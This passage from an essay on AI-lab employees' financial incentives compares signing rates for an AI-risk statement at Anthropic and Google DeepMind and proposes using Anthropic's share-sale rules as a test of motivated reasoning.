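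The labs' signing rates also count against the idea that employees with a larger financial stake speak out less. Anthropic's employees hold shares whose value depends almost entirely on AI, yet by Trask's headcounts they signed Pacing the Frontier at about five times the rate of staff at Google DeepMind, who own stock in a company with many other businesses. The comparison can't show that money has no effect, because Anthropic attracts people who are worried about AI and its chief executive had signed, but it does show that other influences can outweigh money.

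Money seems to matter when a person or a whole workforce could lose nearly everything, as when OpenAI threatened to take away departing employees' equity and when its staff defended Altman. Engineers and executives both face that pressure, so it explains their similarities better than their differences. It may be one reason so few of either group signed the call to ban superintelligence. Where leaders sound more guarded than staff about a bill or a rival's proposal, their duty to speak for the company is the more likely cause.

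Motivated reasoning could still be affecting both groups, and comparing them would not reveal it. Anthropic's sale rules will provide a modest test. After the 2026 results, its employees will have been free to sell almost half their shares. If the value of those shares has been keeping staff quiet or hopeful, more of them should then begin to express alarm.
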